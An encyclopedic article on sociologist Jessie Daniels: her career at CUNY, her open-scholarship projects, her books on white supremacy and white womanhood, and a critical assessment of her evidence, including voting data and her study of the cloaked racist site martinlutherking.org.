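# Jessie Daniels: career and work on race, white supremacy and the internet

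## Education, posts and projects

Jessie Daniels is an American sociologist at Hunter College and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), known for her research on racism and digital media. Scholars and journalists read her mainly for her work on white supremacist groups. She has studied their propaganda since the 1990s, first in printed newsletters and later on websites and social platforms.

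### From Texas to Hunter College

Daniels earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, where, according to Roosevelt House, Hunter's public policy institute, she worked with the sociologist Joe R. Feagin. Feagin became known for his theory of systemic racism, which describes racism in the United States as a structure, not only individual prejudice. He argues that this structure began with slavery and the taking of Native land, and that it still passes wealth, jobs and political power to white people from one generation to the next. Beliefs matter in the theory because they justify the structure to those who gain from it. The theory gives researchers a reason to look for what extremist newsletters share with ordinary politics, as Daniels did in her first book, *White Lies* (1997).

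She then held a Charles Phelps Taft postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Cincinnati, which *Jessie Daniels*, a biography from the New York research institute Data & Society, also lists. There she worked with Patricia Hill Collins, a leading theorist of Black feminism. Collins argues that race, class, gender and sexuality work together, so nobody can calculate a Black woman's position by adding the disadvantage of race to the disadvantage of sex. One person can therefore be disadvantaged by one of these divisions and advantaged by another. Daniels has pursued this idea furthest in the case of white women, most fully in *Nice White Ladies* (2021), which is about their part in white supremacy.

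By the mid-1990s Daniels was teaching at Hofstra University on Long Island. She told Heidi Knoblauch in *Pioneering Digital Sociology* (2014) that her interest in the internet began on the commute. She and a Hofstra colleague, Chris Toulouse, both lived in Brooklyn and spent the train rides talking about how the internet was changing society and the study of it. When *White Lies* came out, she started to wonder whether the groups it described were moving from print to the web. She also began taking her students into computer labs to watch how they searched.

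She soon left the university for the tech industry. As a senior producer at Talk City, an online chat company, she managed the staff who ran live online events for Fortune 500 clients. She had therefore worked at a technology firm, though in events rather than engineering, before she criticized such firms.

A large study at Rikers Island, New York City's biggest jail, brought her back, Daniels writes in her profile on CUNY's Academic Commons. She directed the project, which was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in the early 2000s. The researchers worked with men who were leaving the jail and studied how incarceration affects the health of young men of color. A paper she wrote on race, incarceration and masculinity won the Sarah Mazelis Paper of the Year Award for 2011, a public health prize.

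The Rikers study helps to explain why a specialist in racist propaganda spent years in a school of public health. She had joined Hunter by about 2009, when GC Digital Initiatives, a Graduate Center office, introduced her new book *Cyber Racism* and gave her title as Associate Professor of Urban Public Health. In 2014 her main post was still in public health. She told Knoblauch that she was one of very few sociologists in the department and seldom taught the courses on race and ethnicity that she had taught for years before. She had moved to sociology by 2016, when the author note to *Being a Scholar in the Digital Era*, which she wrote with the librarian Polly Thistlethwaite, listed her as Professor of Sociology and Critical Social Psychology at Hunter and the Graduate Center.

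### White supremacy and digital sociology

Daniels uses "white supremacy" more broadly than most journalists do. Journalist's Resource's *10 tips for covering white supremacy and far-right extremists*, a 2019 guide for reporters, draws on interviews with her and the media researcher Joan Donovan. The guide defines white supremacists narrowly, as people who believe that white people of European descent are genetically superior, but it also quotes Daniels as saying that "the country is steeped in white supremacy." She means a social order that favors white people, whether or not those who live in it subscribe to any theory of race. She also uses the term for the ideology of organized racist groups, so readers have to tell from the context which meaning she intends. The distinction matters when weighing her claims, because evidence about a few organized groups does not by itself establish anything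 about the whole social order.

Daniels treats "digital sociology" as both a subject, how digital technologies shape social life, and a way of working. In the 2014 interview, she argued that sociologists have an obligation to study the internet because they study patterns in human behavior and the internet is changing those patterns. *Jessie Daniels*, her Hunter College staff profile, makes a sharper argument to colleagues who prefer the "real" world to the virtual one, saying that digital technology is already part of daily material life and that the two worlds can't be separated.

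Daniels's project on feminist blogs, under way in 2014, illustrates her methods. A conventional content analysis of printed matter counts how often certain words appear. With digital tools, a researcher can collect far more text and, because bloggers respond to one another, also study the network of conversation. Daniels was also asking bloggers to write a shared history of feminist activism online, which made the people she was studying contributors. She gave teaching as another reason for this approach, because students often handle the technology better than their professors do but lack the critical training to put it in a social context.

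According to Hunter's profile, *Contexts*, the American Sociological Association's magazine, called Daniels a "pioneer in digital sociology". The phrase comes from the Knoblauch interview, and Knoblauch was then program coordinator on a project Daniels led, so it is not quite an independent assessment. Her organizing work is better evidence of her standing. She edited *Digital Sociologies* (2016) with Karen Gregory and Tressie McMillan Cottom, and courses at several universities have adopted it. She helped organize small conferences on the subject alongside the Eastern Sociological Society's meetings, and she has led the American Sociological Association's section on computers, information technologies and media.

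### The case for open scholarship

Daniels wrote for the public online well before she had a theory of why academics should do so. Daniels (2005) wanted her blog *no hateration*, whose title comes from a Mary J. Blige song, to be a place to think about racism, xenophobia and homophobia on the internet and to try out ways of fighting them. In 2007 she and Feagin started a larger blog, RacismReview. It kept her in the field of race while she worked in public health, and it gave her a place to draft. Several of her posts grew into peer-reviewed articles after readers commented on them.

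RacismReview found a large audience by academic standards; few sociology monographs reach a tenth as many readers. In *Newly-Formed JustPublics@365 Receives Research Grant from the Ford Foundation* (2012), the CUNY Graduate Center reported 200,000 unique visitors a month and well over two million since 2007. The monthly figure looks more like a high point than an average, because a blog that had drawn 200,000 people every month from the start would probably have passed two million long before 2012. *Contexts* printed much the same figures in 2014, which suggests that nobody had updated them.

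Her argument centers on that gap in readership. Academics think in terms of journal articles and books, she said in The EDU Ledger's *CUNY Graduate Center Launches Social Justice Initiative*, and hardly consider a podcast or short video that a couple of thousand people might see. Meanwhile, the 24-hour news cycle produces shallow talk about social problems on which researchers have good evidence. She told Knoblauch that the twentieth-century university was a factory in which professors produced "widgets of knowledge", meaning books and articles, and measured success by counting them and their citations. She wanted to add "knowledge streams", which flow out of the university and back into it, and which outsiders can step into when they like.

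Daniels tried to build this with JustPublics@365, named after the Graduate Center's address, 365 Fifth Avenue. The Ford Foundation gave the project $550,000 in November 2012, as Azvedo reported in *Social-Justice Researchers Meet Social Media in New Effort at CUNY*. Daniels ran it with the Graduate Center's provost, Chase Robinson, and Matthew K. Gold, a scholar of the digital humanities. They wanted to bring academics who study inequality together with activists and journalists. One of their meetings, in April 2013, dealt with the criminalization of young people, and the organizers invited anyone to send in a video of up to ninety seconds about their own experience of it.

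JustPublics@365 did most of its teaching in MediaCamp, a series of free workshops, typically three hours long, run with CUNY's journalism school and the Graduate Center library. Academics and activists learned to write an op-ed, appear on television, blog, use Twitter and read the resulting statistics. The project's report on 2013 lists 41 workshops, for which 1,093 people signed up and 403 attended. Its closing notice puts attendance at a thousand or more. That figure may be right, since workshops continued through the fall of 2014, but it is so close to the earlier number of sign-ups that it may count those instead.

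Participants rated their agreement that the workshops were useful on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). The ratings were 1.42 for promoting research beyond the academy, 1.75 for promoting it within the academy, and 1.88 for doing research. These ratings are good, but they came from people who had chosen to attend, and they measure satisfaction rather than whether anyone's research later reached a wider public or changed a policy.

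After the 2014 workshops, the staff closed the office. JustPublics@365 left a series of free e-books on social justice topics, including *From Punishment to Public Health*, and a social media toolkit for academics. It released much of its work under a Creative Commons license so that others could reuse it.

In 2013, the project also helped run an online course on inequality in the Manhattan neighborhood of East Harlem, the first open online course in the Graduate Center's history. People could attend in person or online, and the organizers planned to turn the site afterwards into a collection of research, maps and tools for local activists, as JustPublics@365's *Open Online Course* explains. They called it a "participatory" open online course to distinguish it from the massive open online courses, or MOOCs, that venture capitalists were then funding.

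In their 2016 book *Being a Scholar in the Digital Era*, Daniels and Thistlethwaite criticize commercial online courses. Their main example is the start-up Udacity, which developed a course with faculty at San Jose State University. Students who took it online did worse than students in ordinary classes. Udacity's founder, Sebastian Thrun, attributed this to the students, who he said came from "difficult neighborhoods" and lacked good access to computers. Daniels and Thistlethwaite reply that plenty of research finds online teaching as good as face-to-face teaching, sometimes better, and that it works because of time with the instructor. Recorded lectures for hundreds of thousands of people cannot provide that time. Such courses suit people who already know how to learn. In one study of more than 34,000 people on a course from Coursera, another provider, 80 percent already had a degree.

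Daniels and Thistlethwaite agree with Thrun that students from poorly funded schools arrive at college behind, but they think the course should have been built with those students in mind. They also disagree with administrators who see teaching as an industry with too much labor in it. The book quotes one enthusiast, Richard DeMillo of Georgia Tech, who reports that an online master's degree needed only two extra faculty members for nearly nine thousand extra students. Daniels and Thistlethwaite think this gets education backwards, because the exchange between teacher and student is the valuable part and it does not scale. If they are right, though, the open model is expensive. *The InQ13 POOC*, an article on the East Harlem course by Daniels, Gold and colleagues, has sixteen authors, and the course had a foundation grant, so few colleges could run such courses often.

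Career credit is a more awkward problem for the individual scholar. Hiring and tenure committees count books and articles, so a junior academic who spends a year on blog posts and workshops may have little to show them. In May 2014, JustPublics@365 held a panel on a related question, whether new PhDs should put their dissertations online. The American Historical Association had urged universities in 2013 to let history graduates keep theirs private for up to six years, because it feared publishers would reject a book whose first draft was free to read. Publishers mostly disagreed. In one survey, most university press editors were willing to consider such books, and the head of the presses' association talked to fifteen of them and found none that refused. The remaining obstacle was that hiring and tenure committees still expected a book.

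Daniels had two answers, the first of which was to measure other things. The Ford grant was partly for a program of "altmetrics", counts of how research travels outside journals, and she hoped later to trace what a mention of an article on Twitter did for social justice. Tying a mention to a change in the world is much harder than counting mentions, and a committee has no particular reason to accept the count in its place. Her second answer was her own practice of using blog posts as first drafts of journal articles. This is more convincing, since any committee knows how to assess an article, but it works by turning the posts back into conventional publications. She was also already a professor when she made the case, and had less to lose than the graduate students in her workshops.

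Daniels and the sociologist Arlene Stein wrote *Going Public*, a guide to writing for wider audiences that extends the same program to social scientists in general. Daniels's Academic Commons profile dates the book to 2018, but that may be a year off. The profile also dates *Being a Scholar in the Digital Era* to 2017, while the publisher gives July 29, 2016.

### An unfinished book and her present post

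Daniels has announced some books that she has not published. Around 2013 the Center for the Humanities' *Jessie Daniels* listed her next book as a study of propaganda called *Google Bombs, Astroturf and cloaked sites*, and mentioned plans for another on how television and YouTube display poverty and ill health. In 2019 Journalist's Resource listed a different book as forthcoming, *Tweet Storm*, about how the far right grew and white supremacy entered the mainstream with help from technology companies and the media. Hunter's profile now lists her as working on *Combating the Far Right: In the Streets, Online and Around the World*, the successor to *White Lies* and *Cyber Racism*. It may be *Tweet Storm* under a new name, with the focus moved from how the far right grew to how to oppose it. Neither title has been published, and *Nice White Ladies* remains her latest book.

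Hunter lists Daniels as a Full Professor, though some biographies call her a distinguished professor, which is a separate and higher rank at CUNY. She directs Hunter's master's program in Applied Digital Sociology, where students take statistics, research methods and critical theory. She is also affiliate faculty in Africana Studies, Critical Social Psychology and Sociology at the Graduate Center.

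Her ties outside CUNY are less certain. Hunter still describes her as a Faculty Associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, but the center's *People* page did not list her on December 2, 2026. That affiliation has probably lapsed. Daniels was a fellow at Data & Society in 2018–19. Its undated biography of her, written after *Nice White Ladies* came out, describes her as an affiliate and also mentions a connection with the Oxford Internet Institute.

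## Is white supremacy a fringe belief or a mainstream one?

From *White Lies* to *Nice White Ladies*, Daniels has argued that white supremacy is not confined to a small fringe. There is considerable evidence for the fringe view. Few Americans join racist organizations, and far fewer do so than a century ago. In *The Algorithmic Rise of the “Alt-Right”* (2018), Daniels herself gives figures of about five million Ku Klux Klan members in the mid-1920s and a little over 300,000 registered users of Stormfront, a white nationalist website. Registering also takes much less commitment than joining the Klan did. Even people inside the movement have said it was marginal until recently. William H. Regnery II, a multimillionaire who paid for white nationalist publishing, said it was once a conversation for the bathroom and only later reached "the front parlor."

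People also differ in what they want. Organized white supremacists believe Black people are inferior by birth and want a state for white people alone. A voter who resents affirmative action may be mistaken or prejudiced without sharing that belief or that goal. Calling both white supremacists obscures a distinction that matters when deciding whom to watch and whom to argue with. It may even help the extremists, who want recruits to believe that most white people secretly agree with them.

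Daniels uses "white supremacy" broadly to mean a social order, and in that sense a small number of Klan members wouldn't make it fringe. This definition answers only part of the question, because the ideas of white supremacist groups could still be marginal. She examined whether they are in her first book.

### The newsletters in *White Lies*

For *White Lies* (1997), Daniels analyzed more than 300 publications from various white supremacist organizations. They included the newsletter of former Klan leader David Duke's National Association for the Advancement of White People, whose name imitates that of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Studying several organizations together guards against mistaking one leader's obsessions for a shared ideology. Daniels read the publications as discourse, asking how their writers constructed "whites," "blacks" and "Jews" through claims about what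 each group is like, what it threatens and what it deserves. This kind of reading can show how an ideology fits together but not how many subscribers believed it, because newsletters record the views of the people who wrote and edited them.

*Nice White Ladies and Other White Lies* (Harbin, 2021) quotes the preface, in which Daniels discloses that her grandfather briefly belonged to the Klan in the 1920s. She learned this during the research, so it can't have been her reason for starting. She considered it part of her "standpoint," the social position from which a researcher sees her subject, and worried that critics would attribute the book to guilt.

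Daniels found that the newsletters' ideas about race were also ideas about sex. White men dominate the material as defenders of a race under threat, while white women appear only in what she calls "glimpses." The newsletters portray Black men as rapists, Black women as "welfare queens," and Jews as bankers and the secret rulers of a "Zionist Occupied Government," or ZOG. They also attack Jewish feminists with a slur for lesbians. These portrayals depend on one another. The story of the Black rapist requires a white woman as victim and a white man as protector, so it also prescribes a role for white women.

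The "welfare queen" is the easiest of these figures to match with mainstream politics. Chicago newspapers used the phrase in the 1970s for Linda Taylor, a woman who cheated several benefit programs, and Ronald Reagan made her story famous in his 1976 presidential campaign. Bill Clinton ran in 1992 on a promise to end welfare as Americans knew it. Daniels names two politicians, Clinton and Pat Buchanan, when she says that the newsletters' talking points resonated with the mainstream. The newsletters and the campaign speeches both complained that idle people were living on the money of those who work, but Clinton wanted welfare recipients to take jobs, while the newsletters' publishers wanted to separate the races.

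This example supports Daniels's thesis that the groups' ideology is close to core American values, but the newspapers and Reagan used the phrase first, so the fringe seems to have borrowed it from the mainstream. The example is not evidence that the newsletters shaped national politics. To show that, a researcher would need something distinctive, such as an odd phrase or a factual error, that appeared in a newsletter first and in a speech later, and preferably a person who carried it from one to the other. To show a common source, she would need an earlier text or stereotype that both sides drew on.

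A comparison sample of ordinary magazines from the period would also help, by showing how often the same themes appear there and which never do. Anyone who searches 300 newsletters for echoes of ordinary politics will find some. ZOG clearly has no match in mainstream politics, since neither Clinton nor Reagan told voters that Jews secretly ran the government. The resemblance is close for welfare and crime but much weaker for the conspiracy theory, which someone who considers white supremacy a fringe belief could fairly call the most distinctive part of the ideology.

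Daniels's 2018 article comes closer to showing influence. She traces how Pepe the Frog, a harmless cartoon character, spread from the message board 4chan, where white nationalists mixed him with Nazi propaganda, to Twitter and then, in August 2016, to a speech by Hillary Clinton. The sequence is clear, but Clinton was warning against the alt-right, so it shows that extremists could get attention, not that they won agreement. An anonymous activist boasted that they had pushed white nationalism into "a very mainstream position", but this is weak evidence because he had reason to exaggerate. Daniels also notes that Donald Trump retweeted accounts that used the hashtag #whitegenocide. Those retweets are direct contact between a presidential candidate and white nationalist accounts, though retweeting one message doesn't prove agreement with the others.

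The best evidence for a common source is the belief that white people are now the victims of discrimination, which Duke built into the name of his organization. In *Whitelash*, the law professor Terry Smith writes that a majority of white Americans think discrimination against whites is at least as big a problem as discrimination against minorities. Yet in a 2017 poll by NPR and Harvard, only 19 percent of white people said they had experienced it when applying for a job. Most people who hold the belief have presumably never seen a racist newsletter, so they must have got it elsewhere. This supports Daniels's view, since it shows that one of the extremists' themes is also mainstream. But a person can overestimate discrimination against whites without thinking them superior, so the belief doesn't make someone a white supremacist in the narrow sense.

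Other scholars have made bolder claims. In a book on white nationalist women reviewed by Kosciesza (2022), Anderson argues that Sarah Palin's 2008 vice-presidential campaign tested white nationalist ideology on conservatives in color-blind language, which avoids mentioning race. This claim needs the same proof as any other claim of influence, and similar rhetoric alone does not prove it.

Redlin (1998) reviewed *White Lies* for *disClosure*, a journal of social theory, together with *White Trash*, a collection on race and class in America. By pairing them, Redlin placed *White Lies* among studies of whiteness as much as studies of extremism. Harbin, who read the book after leaving academia, wrote that its preface gave her "solidarity and a path." She valued Daniels's candor about her own family, but that praise doesn't address whether the book's comparison of white supremacy with mainstream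 politics is sound.

### *Nice White Ladies* and its readers

The protected white woman, a minor figure in the newsletters, became the subject of *Nice White Ladies*. Daniels's working title in 2019 was "From Barbecue Beckys to Pink Pussy Hats," according to the Berkman Klein Center. "Barbecue Becky" was the name internet users gave a white woman who called the police about Black people barbecuing in an Oakland park, and protesters wore the hats at the 2017 Women's March. Daniels wanted to cover both women who call the police on Black people and women who march for equality but think racism is somebody else's problem.

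Part of Daniels's argument is historical. In a favorable review of her book *Nice White Ladies*, Publishers Weekly notes that white women owned enslaved people and that some white suffragists opposed the vote for Black men. Her argument about the present depends less on malice. One example, which appears early in her publisher's summary, is school choice. When white mothers look for the "best" schools for their children, white families end up in the same few schools, and the district becomes segregated again even though none of them wanted that. Kirkus Reviews lists inheritance and jobs as other ways in which white women keep an advantage.

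This is her most persuasive argument, because it doesn't assume that anyone is secretly bigoted and researchers can check it against enrollment records. It also shows the disagreement over words, since someone who thinks white supremacy is a fringe belief can accept every step and still call the result segregation, keeping "white supremacy" for people who want that result. It is less clear why white women in particular should answer for it. Daniels's reply for schools is that mothers are still expected to be the primary parents. It is harder to see a reply for inheritance, since white men benefit from it too.

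The "Karen" memes are a more obvious case. *Critical Reflections on White Womanhood in US Catholic Theology* (2023), in which Jessica Coblentz and other theologians discuss the book, quotes the media scholar Apryl Williams's definition of a Karen as a white woman who patrols Black people in public and calls the police over things that are not crimes. According to Harvard Law School, Williams traces the habit to ideas from slavery. Daniels links it to the 1955 lynching of 14-year-old Emmett Till in Mississippi, after a white woman, Carolyn Bryant, accused him of accosting her. The comparison explains why such a call is dangerous even when the caller is only annoyed. It doesn't establish how common the calls are, since the videos that spread are the most shocking ones.

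Daniels also criticizes white feminism. She objects to feminists who divide the world into men and women and leave out race, to those who rely on police and prisons to protect women, and to corporate feminism such as Sheryl Sandberg's "Lean In," which tells women to try harder. At Data & Society's *Network Book Forum*, she said that when feminism leaves out race, it "is inevitably mapped onto white supremacy." For example, more police may make a white woman safer and a Black woman's son less safe, and a feminist who considers only gender will miss the second effect. But "inevitably" is too strong, because a campaign for equal pay, for instance, could ignore race and still help Black women.

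She also argues that white women damage their own mental health by suppressing anger and unhappiness to stay nice, and she connects this to rising suicide rates among middle-aged white women. Coblentz accepts part of the argument, citing research that ties depression to the silencing of negative feelings. But she points out that mental illness also has biological and family causes and that most of it does not end in suicide, so suppressed emotion can't by itself explain a steep rise in deaths.

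Daniels asks her readers to leave all-white spaces, repair harm they have done and build forms of kinship beyond the white nuclear family. Publishers Weekly found this "actionable," and Kirkus named the book one of the best of 2021. But the New York Journal of Books reviewer thought the book, though gripping, was more like a collection of essays than a whole, with examples "stronger than the analysis they feed." The reviewer also complained that few of Daniels's eight closing recommendations involve action outside the "white lady bubble." This last criticism is serious, because if the damage comes from how school districts and inheritance work, personal change will repair little of it unless it leads to politics. Coblentz and her colleagues think Daniels does want it to lead there, through sustained collective action.

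Arreche (2022), in *A White woman takes on the problem of nice White ladies*, admired the book, especially its account of how white supremacy depends on the heterosexual family, but wanted a clearer definition of niceness. Daniels applies the word both to Ellen DeGeneres, who avoids confrontation, and to Patty McCloskey, who pointed a gun at Black Lives Matter protesters in St. Louis. A concept that broad explains little about either woman. Daniels said in an interview on Podknife's *Nice White Ladies with Jessie Daniels* that white people who are uncomfortable with her message are "holding on to whiteness in some way." Some surely are, but others may have spotted a weak argument, and treating discomfort as confirmation makes it hard to tell the difference.

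In November 2021 Daniels discussed the book in Jackson, Mississippi, with Louwanda Evans, a sociologist at Millsaps College, and Benjamin Saulsberry of the Emmett Till Interpretive Center. Evans said she was one of two Black women on the college's faculty and was surrounded by nice white ladies all the time. "It's hard for me to trust white women," she said, as the Mississippi Free Press reported. Her remark is one person's testimony, but it bears directly on whether white supremacy is fringe or mainstream, because she was describing women she meets every day, not members of a racist group. Saulsberry agreed that Bryant had used the legal system as a weapon, but added that nobody knows who first told her husband about Till, and that her husband had confronted her. Daniels acknowledged the allegations of abuse in the marriage but said Bryant still had agency and must take responsibility for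 what followed.

### How white women voted

The New York Journal of Books reviewer also wished that Daniels had looked more deeply at white women's support for Trump. In the 2018 article, she had written that 53 percent of white women preferred him in 2016 and treated the result as part of a white backlash. The figure was widely reported at the time, and two days after the election, Reason (2016) had already collected headlines that blamed white women.

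The claim that most white women voted for Trump in 2016 came from early exit polls, as the journalist Jonathan Chait explained in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *No, White Women Didn’t Vote for Trump* (2020). The final exit poll showed 52 percent of white women voting for Trump and 43 percent for Clinton. *Donald Trump Didn't Really Win 52% of White Women in 2016* (Ball, 2018) explains what was wrong with that poll. Voters who agree to be interviewed at polling places are not typical, and the poll implied that half of all voters had college degrees, which would have required 97 percent of the country's graduates to vote.

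Pew Research Center's *For Most Trump Voters, ‘Very Warm’ Feelings for Him Endured* (2018) used a better method. Researchers surveyed a national panel just after the 2016 election, then looked for each person in five commercial voter files to confirm who had voted. Among the 3,014 confirmed voters, 47 percent of white women chose Trump and 45 percent chose Clinton. People still reported their choice of candidate themselves, but the overall result came within a point of the official count. Pew's later tables, *2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022 Voter demographics, based on validated voters* (2023), give a margin of error of 4.9 points for white women voters, so Trump's true share could have been almost 52 percent. The best estimate is that he won more of them than Clinton did, but not a majority.

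The tables and Pew Research Center's *Voting patterns in the 2024 election* (2025) allow a comparison across three elections:

| Election | Trump's lead among white women | Trump's lead among white men |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 points (47–45) | 30 points (62–32) |
| 2020 | 8 points (53–45) | 17 points (57–40) |
| 2024 | 4 points | 20 points |

So the figure of 53 percent of white women voting for Trump was wrong for 2016 but right for 2020. His four-point lead among white women in 2024 works out to about 51 percent, if minor candidates took 2 percent of their votes, as they did among all voters. AP VoteCast, a separate survey, also found that slightly more than half voted for him, according to Fortune's *Trump gained more women, Hispanic and Black voters in 2024* (2024). An article that Portside reposted after that election said Trump had won a majority of white women for the third time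 running, but by Pew's count it was the second.

Correcting the number weakens Daniels's argument only modestly. In 2016, women who were not white chose Clinton by 82 percent to 16, so the gap between them and white women was far larger than the corrected gap among white women. But the vote is poor evidence of a backlash, because white women have narrowly favored Republican presidential candidates for most of the past 70 years, according to Fortune (2021), and many of Trump's voters were voting as they usually did. Junn and Masuoka, in *Women Voters*, are closer to Daniels's own thinking when they argue that racial privilege gives white women more real choice between the parties than women of color have. On that account, race shapes even a routine Republican vote, but that doesn't mean the voter holds white supremacist beliefs.

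The figures also reveal little about the progressive women whom *Nice White Ladies* criticizes most sharply. Ball reports that in 2016 Trump won 56 percent of white women without a college degree but only 35 percent of those with one. Many of the well-meaning women in the book probably voted against him every time, and Daniels's claim about them concerns what they do outside elections, such as where they send their children to school.

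## How the internet changed white supremacist propaganda

In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told governments to keep out of the internet and promised a world that anyone could enter without prejudice on account of race. A year later, a telecom company made the same promise in an advertisement that described the internet as a place with no race or gender, only minds. The promise was partly plausible because most people online then communicated by text, and strangers who can't see each other have less to go on if they want to discriminate. But some people went online specifically to talk about race. Don Black, a former Grand Wizard of the Ku Klux Klan, had already set up the white supremacist website Stormfront by the time the advertisement ran.

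Other people worried that hate sites would recruit whoever came across them. Karen Mock warned in 2000 that millions were being exposed to hate propaganda "at the flick of a switch," and Lynne Lamberg wrote in *Psychiatric News* that the sites aggressively pursued children.

Two more explanations were offered for the alt-right, the white nationalist movement that organized largely online in the 2010s. One attributes the movement to status anxiety among white men who feel they are losing social power. The other treats it as a by-product of internet culture, including memes and "filter bubbles," in which people see mainly what they already agree with. In *The Algorithmic Rise of the “Alt-Right”*, Daniels objects that people who give the first explanation tend to ignore the internet, while those who give the second don't take white nationalism seriously. She thinks an adequate account needs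 to cover both.

### From newsletters to Stormfront

In her second book, *Cyber Racism* (2009), Daniels followed the groups from *White Lies* onto the web. The title is a term for white supremacist activity and expression online across national borders, which she credits to the sociologist Les Back. Some groups never went online, and others changed little when they did. Tom Metzger, a former Klan leader, put the newsletter, cable television show and radio broadcasts of his White Aryan Resistance on a website. Daniels describes the site in *Race, Civil Rights, and Hate Speech in the Digital Era* (2008), a chapter in a volume on young people and digital media. Most of the site sent information one way, and anyone who wanted a T-shirt had to print out a form and mail a check. Metzger also offered racist computer games to attract boys, but they were crude, and he later removed them.

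Black and David Duke understood the medium better. Duke predicted in 1998 that the internet would begin "a chain reaction of racial enlightenment." Black built Stormfront around a discussion board, so its readers, unlike newsletter subscribers, could reply to one another. He banned racial slurs and violent threats. The site also marked members' birthdays. It had 5,000 registered users in January 2002 and 52,566 in June 2005. HuffPost reported that it claimed nearly 214,000 by 2011.

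*Cyber Racism* also examines a women's forum on Stormfront, where some members supported equal pay and other liberal feminist causes along with white nationalism. This is better evidence for Daniels's later criticism of white feminism than most of what she offers in *Nice White Ladies*, because these women held both sets of beliefs. It shows that the two are compatible, but does not establish her claim that one inevitably leads to the other.

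Daniels did not think Stormfront's growth proved that the site was recruiting. Registered accounts accumulate over time, and in most online communities about 90 percent of people read without posting. She also found little research to support the fear of online recruitment. Lee and Leets had tested how stories on hate sites affected adolescents and found minimal effects among those who rarely saw explicit messages. Blazak had spent seven years studying white supremacist groups in the Pacific Northwest and found that they recruited almost entirely in person, over years. They looked for young white men under strain, for example after factory layoffs or after a school introduced a multicultural curriculum. Blazak's work supports the status-anxiety explanation, at least for the people who joined.

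Daniels was more troubled that so many people went looking for Stormfront, which she took as a sign that white supremacy was part of the wider culture. So few accounts on a site open to the whole world are weak evidence of that. In 2008 she still thought Black's or Metzger's organization had only a remote chance of becoming a serious political contender.

Open hate sites could do serious harm without recruiting anybody. Daniels's example is Bonnie Jouhari, a white fair-housing worker with a biracial daughter. In 1998 a white supremacist site showed pictures of Jouhari's workplace exploding, and it later carried attacks on her daughter. A car began following Jouhari home, she received harassing phone calls, and she and her daughter moved several times, once across the country. Daniels overstates the case when she writes that Jouhari's appeals to the authorities were futile. In 2000 a federal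 housing judge ordered the man behind the site to pay Jouhari and her daughter about $1.1 million, though that was long after the threats began.

### The disguised site about Martin Luther King

Daniels thought disguised sites were more dangerous to ordinary readers than open ones. The researcher Michael Best said he had been online since the 1980s and had never come across hate material by accident. Daniels agreed with him only about open sites. A student researching the civil rights movement has no reason to visit Stormfront but could easily click on a disguised site about Martin Luther King. Daniels feared that such sites would change what people think they know. A reader who would reject claims about King in a Klan newsletter might accept them from a site that looks educational, and begin to doubt that the movement deserved its victories.

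She called such pages "cloaked" sites. Her 2008 chapter traces the term to a 2001 article by Ray and Marsh, though some accounts credit her with coining it, and her own phrase "what I call a 'cloaked site'" encourages this. Daniels broadened the term to cover other hidden agendas, such as an anti-abortion site that looks like a source of reproductive health advice. One of her examples of a racist cloaked site, American Civil Rights Review, defended slavery with excerpts from interviews that government workers had recorded with former slaves in the 1930s. The site's owner, a member of a neo-Nazi organization, chose passages in which elderly people spoke fondly of their former owners. The interviews were primary sources, so the site could mislead even a student who had learned to look for such sources.

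Her main example was martinlutherking.org, which belonged to Black. Her writings variously date the domain to 1998 and 1999; HuffPost says it was registered on January 14, 1999. Daniels learned of the site when one of her students found it in a search. It offered a quiz for students and called itself, as Education Week (2008) noted, "a valuable resource for teachers and students alike." Further in, it denied that King was a legitimate minister and spread stories about his sex life and alleged communist ties, according to Salon (2000). It also carried a chapter by Duke about Jews and civil rights, and The Daily Beast found flyers for children to hand out at school that called for the repeal of the King holiday. Some of the material was true, which made the site harder to dismiss for anyone who checked one claim and found it correct. King did plagiarize parts of his dissertation, as a Boston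 University committee concluded in 1991.

The site barely hid who ran it. A link at the bottom of the first page read "Hosted by Stormfront," and *Salon* had reported who was behind the site within about a year of its registration. Daniels replies that about 85 percent of people never scroll that far. The address also misled visitors. One young man told her that "dot org" must mean that the owners were dedicated to King, but anyone could register such a name. Teachers who told students to check the last three letters of a web address were therefore making the problem worse.

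Google regularly listed the site third or fourth in searches for King's name. In 2011 it was third on Google, Yahoo and Bing, while the King Center, the memorial organization that Coretta Scott King founded, was seventh on Google. These rankings are good evidence that many people had the chance to click on the site, but it is harder to establish how many did and what they believed afterwards.

Daniels used estimates from Alexa, a web traffic company, to address the first of these questions. Alexa's graphs for the Stormfront site and the King Center looked much alike, with peaks around the King holiday in January and during Black History Month in February. She inferred that people looking for legitimate information may well have been ending up at the wrong site. That is possible, but traffic to any two sites about King would peak at those times, regardless of who was visiting them or why.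 Her statement that both sites received tens of millions of hits is also doubtful, because Alexa normally reported reach per million internet users.

Some visitors certainly knew what they were looking at. A student's evaluation of the site, posted by McDaniel College, found only 92 sites that linked to it, most of which taught people how to evaluate websites. Such lessons would naturally fall around the King holiday, when teachers were already covering him. Google also counts links when it ranks pages, so the teachers who warned against the site may have helped keep it near the top.

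The graphs differed only around Coretta Scott King's death, when traffic to the King Center jumped and traffic to the Stormfront site did not. This slightly weakens Daniels's inference, because traffic to both sites should have risen if they were drawing on the same confused public. However, people searching that day may have typed the widow's name instead of her husband's. Daniels dates the death to January 31, 2005, but Coretta Scott King died on January 30, 2006, and the news broke the next day, so Daniels probably has the right day on the graph and the wrong year.

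### What the teenagers saw

Her interviews are more useful than the traffic figures. Daniels watched people aged 15 to 19 search for information on King and asked them to judge the sites they found. She also showed them cloaked sites paired with legitimate ones. Even high-achieving students who used the web with ease struggled to tell which to trust. Daniels doesn't say in the chapter how many people took part or how she chose them, so the finding doesn't show how common the difficulty was. She refers readers to a paper she gave at a sociology conference in 2006.

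In the only interview Daniels quotes at length, a seventeen-year-old said the Stormfront page "looks good to me" and liked its link to King's dissertation because she valued primary sources. The link led to the plagiarism charge. She didn't recognize Duke's name, but when she came to a hostile quotation on the first page, she took it as an example of how people had tried to undermine King. The site had deceived her about who wrote it, but at that point she read its propaganda as a record of other people's prejudice. The exchange does not show that she thought any less of King. *HuffPost* describes New York students who did, and who wrote reports calling him a con man or saying the holiday should be abolished, but it doesn't name the school or say how many students there were.

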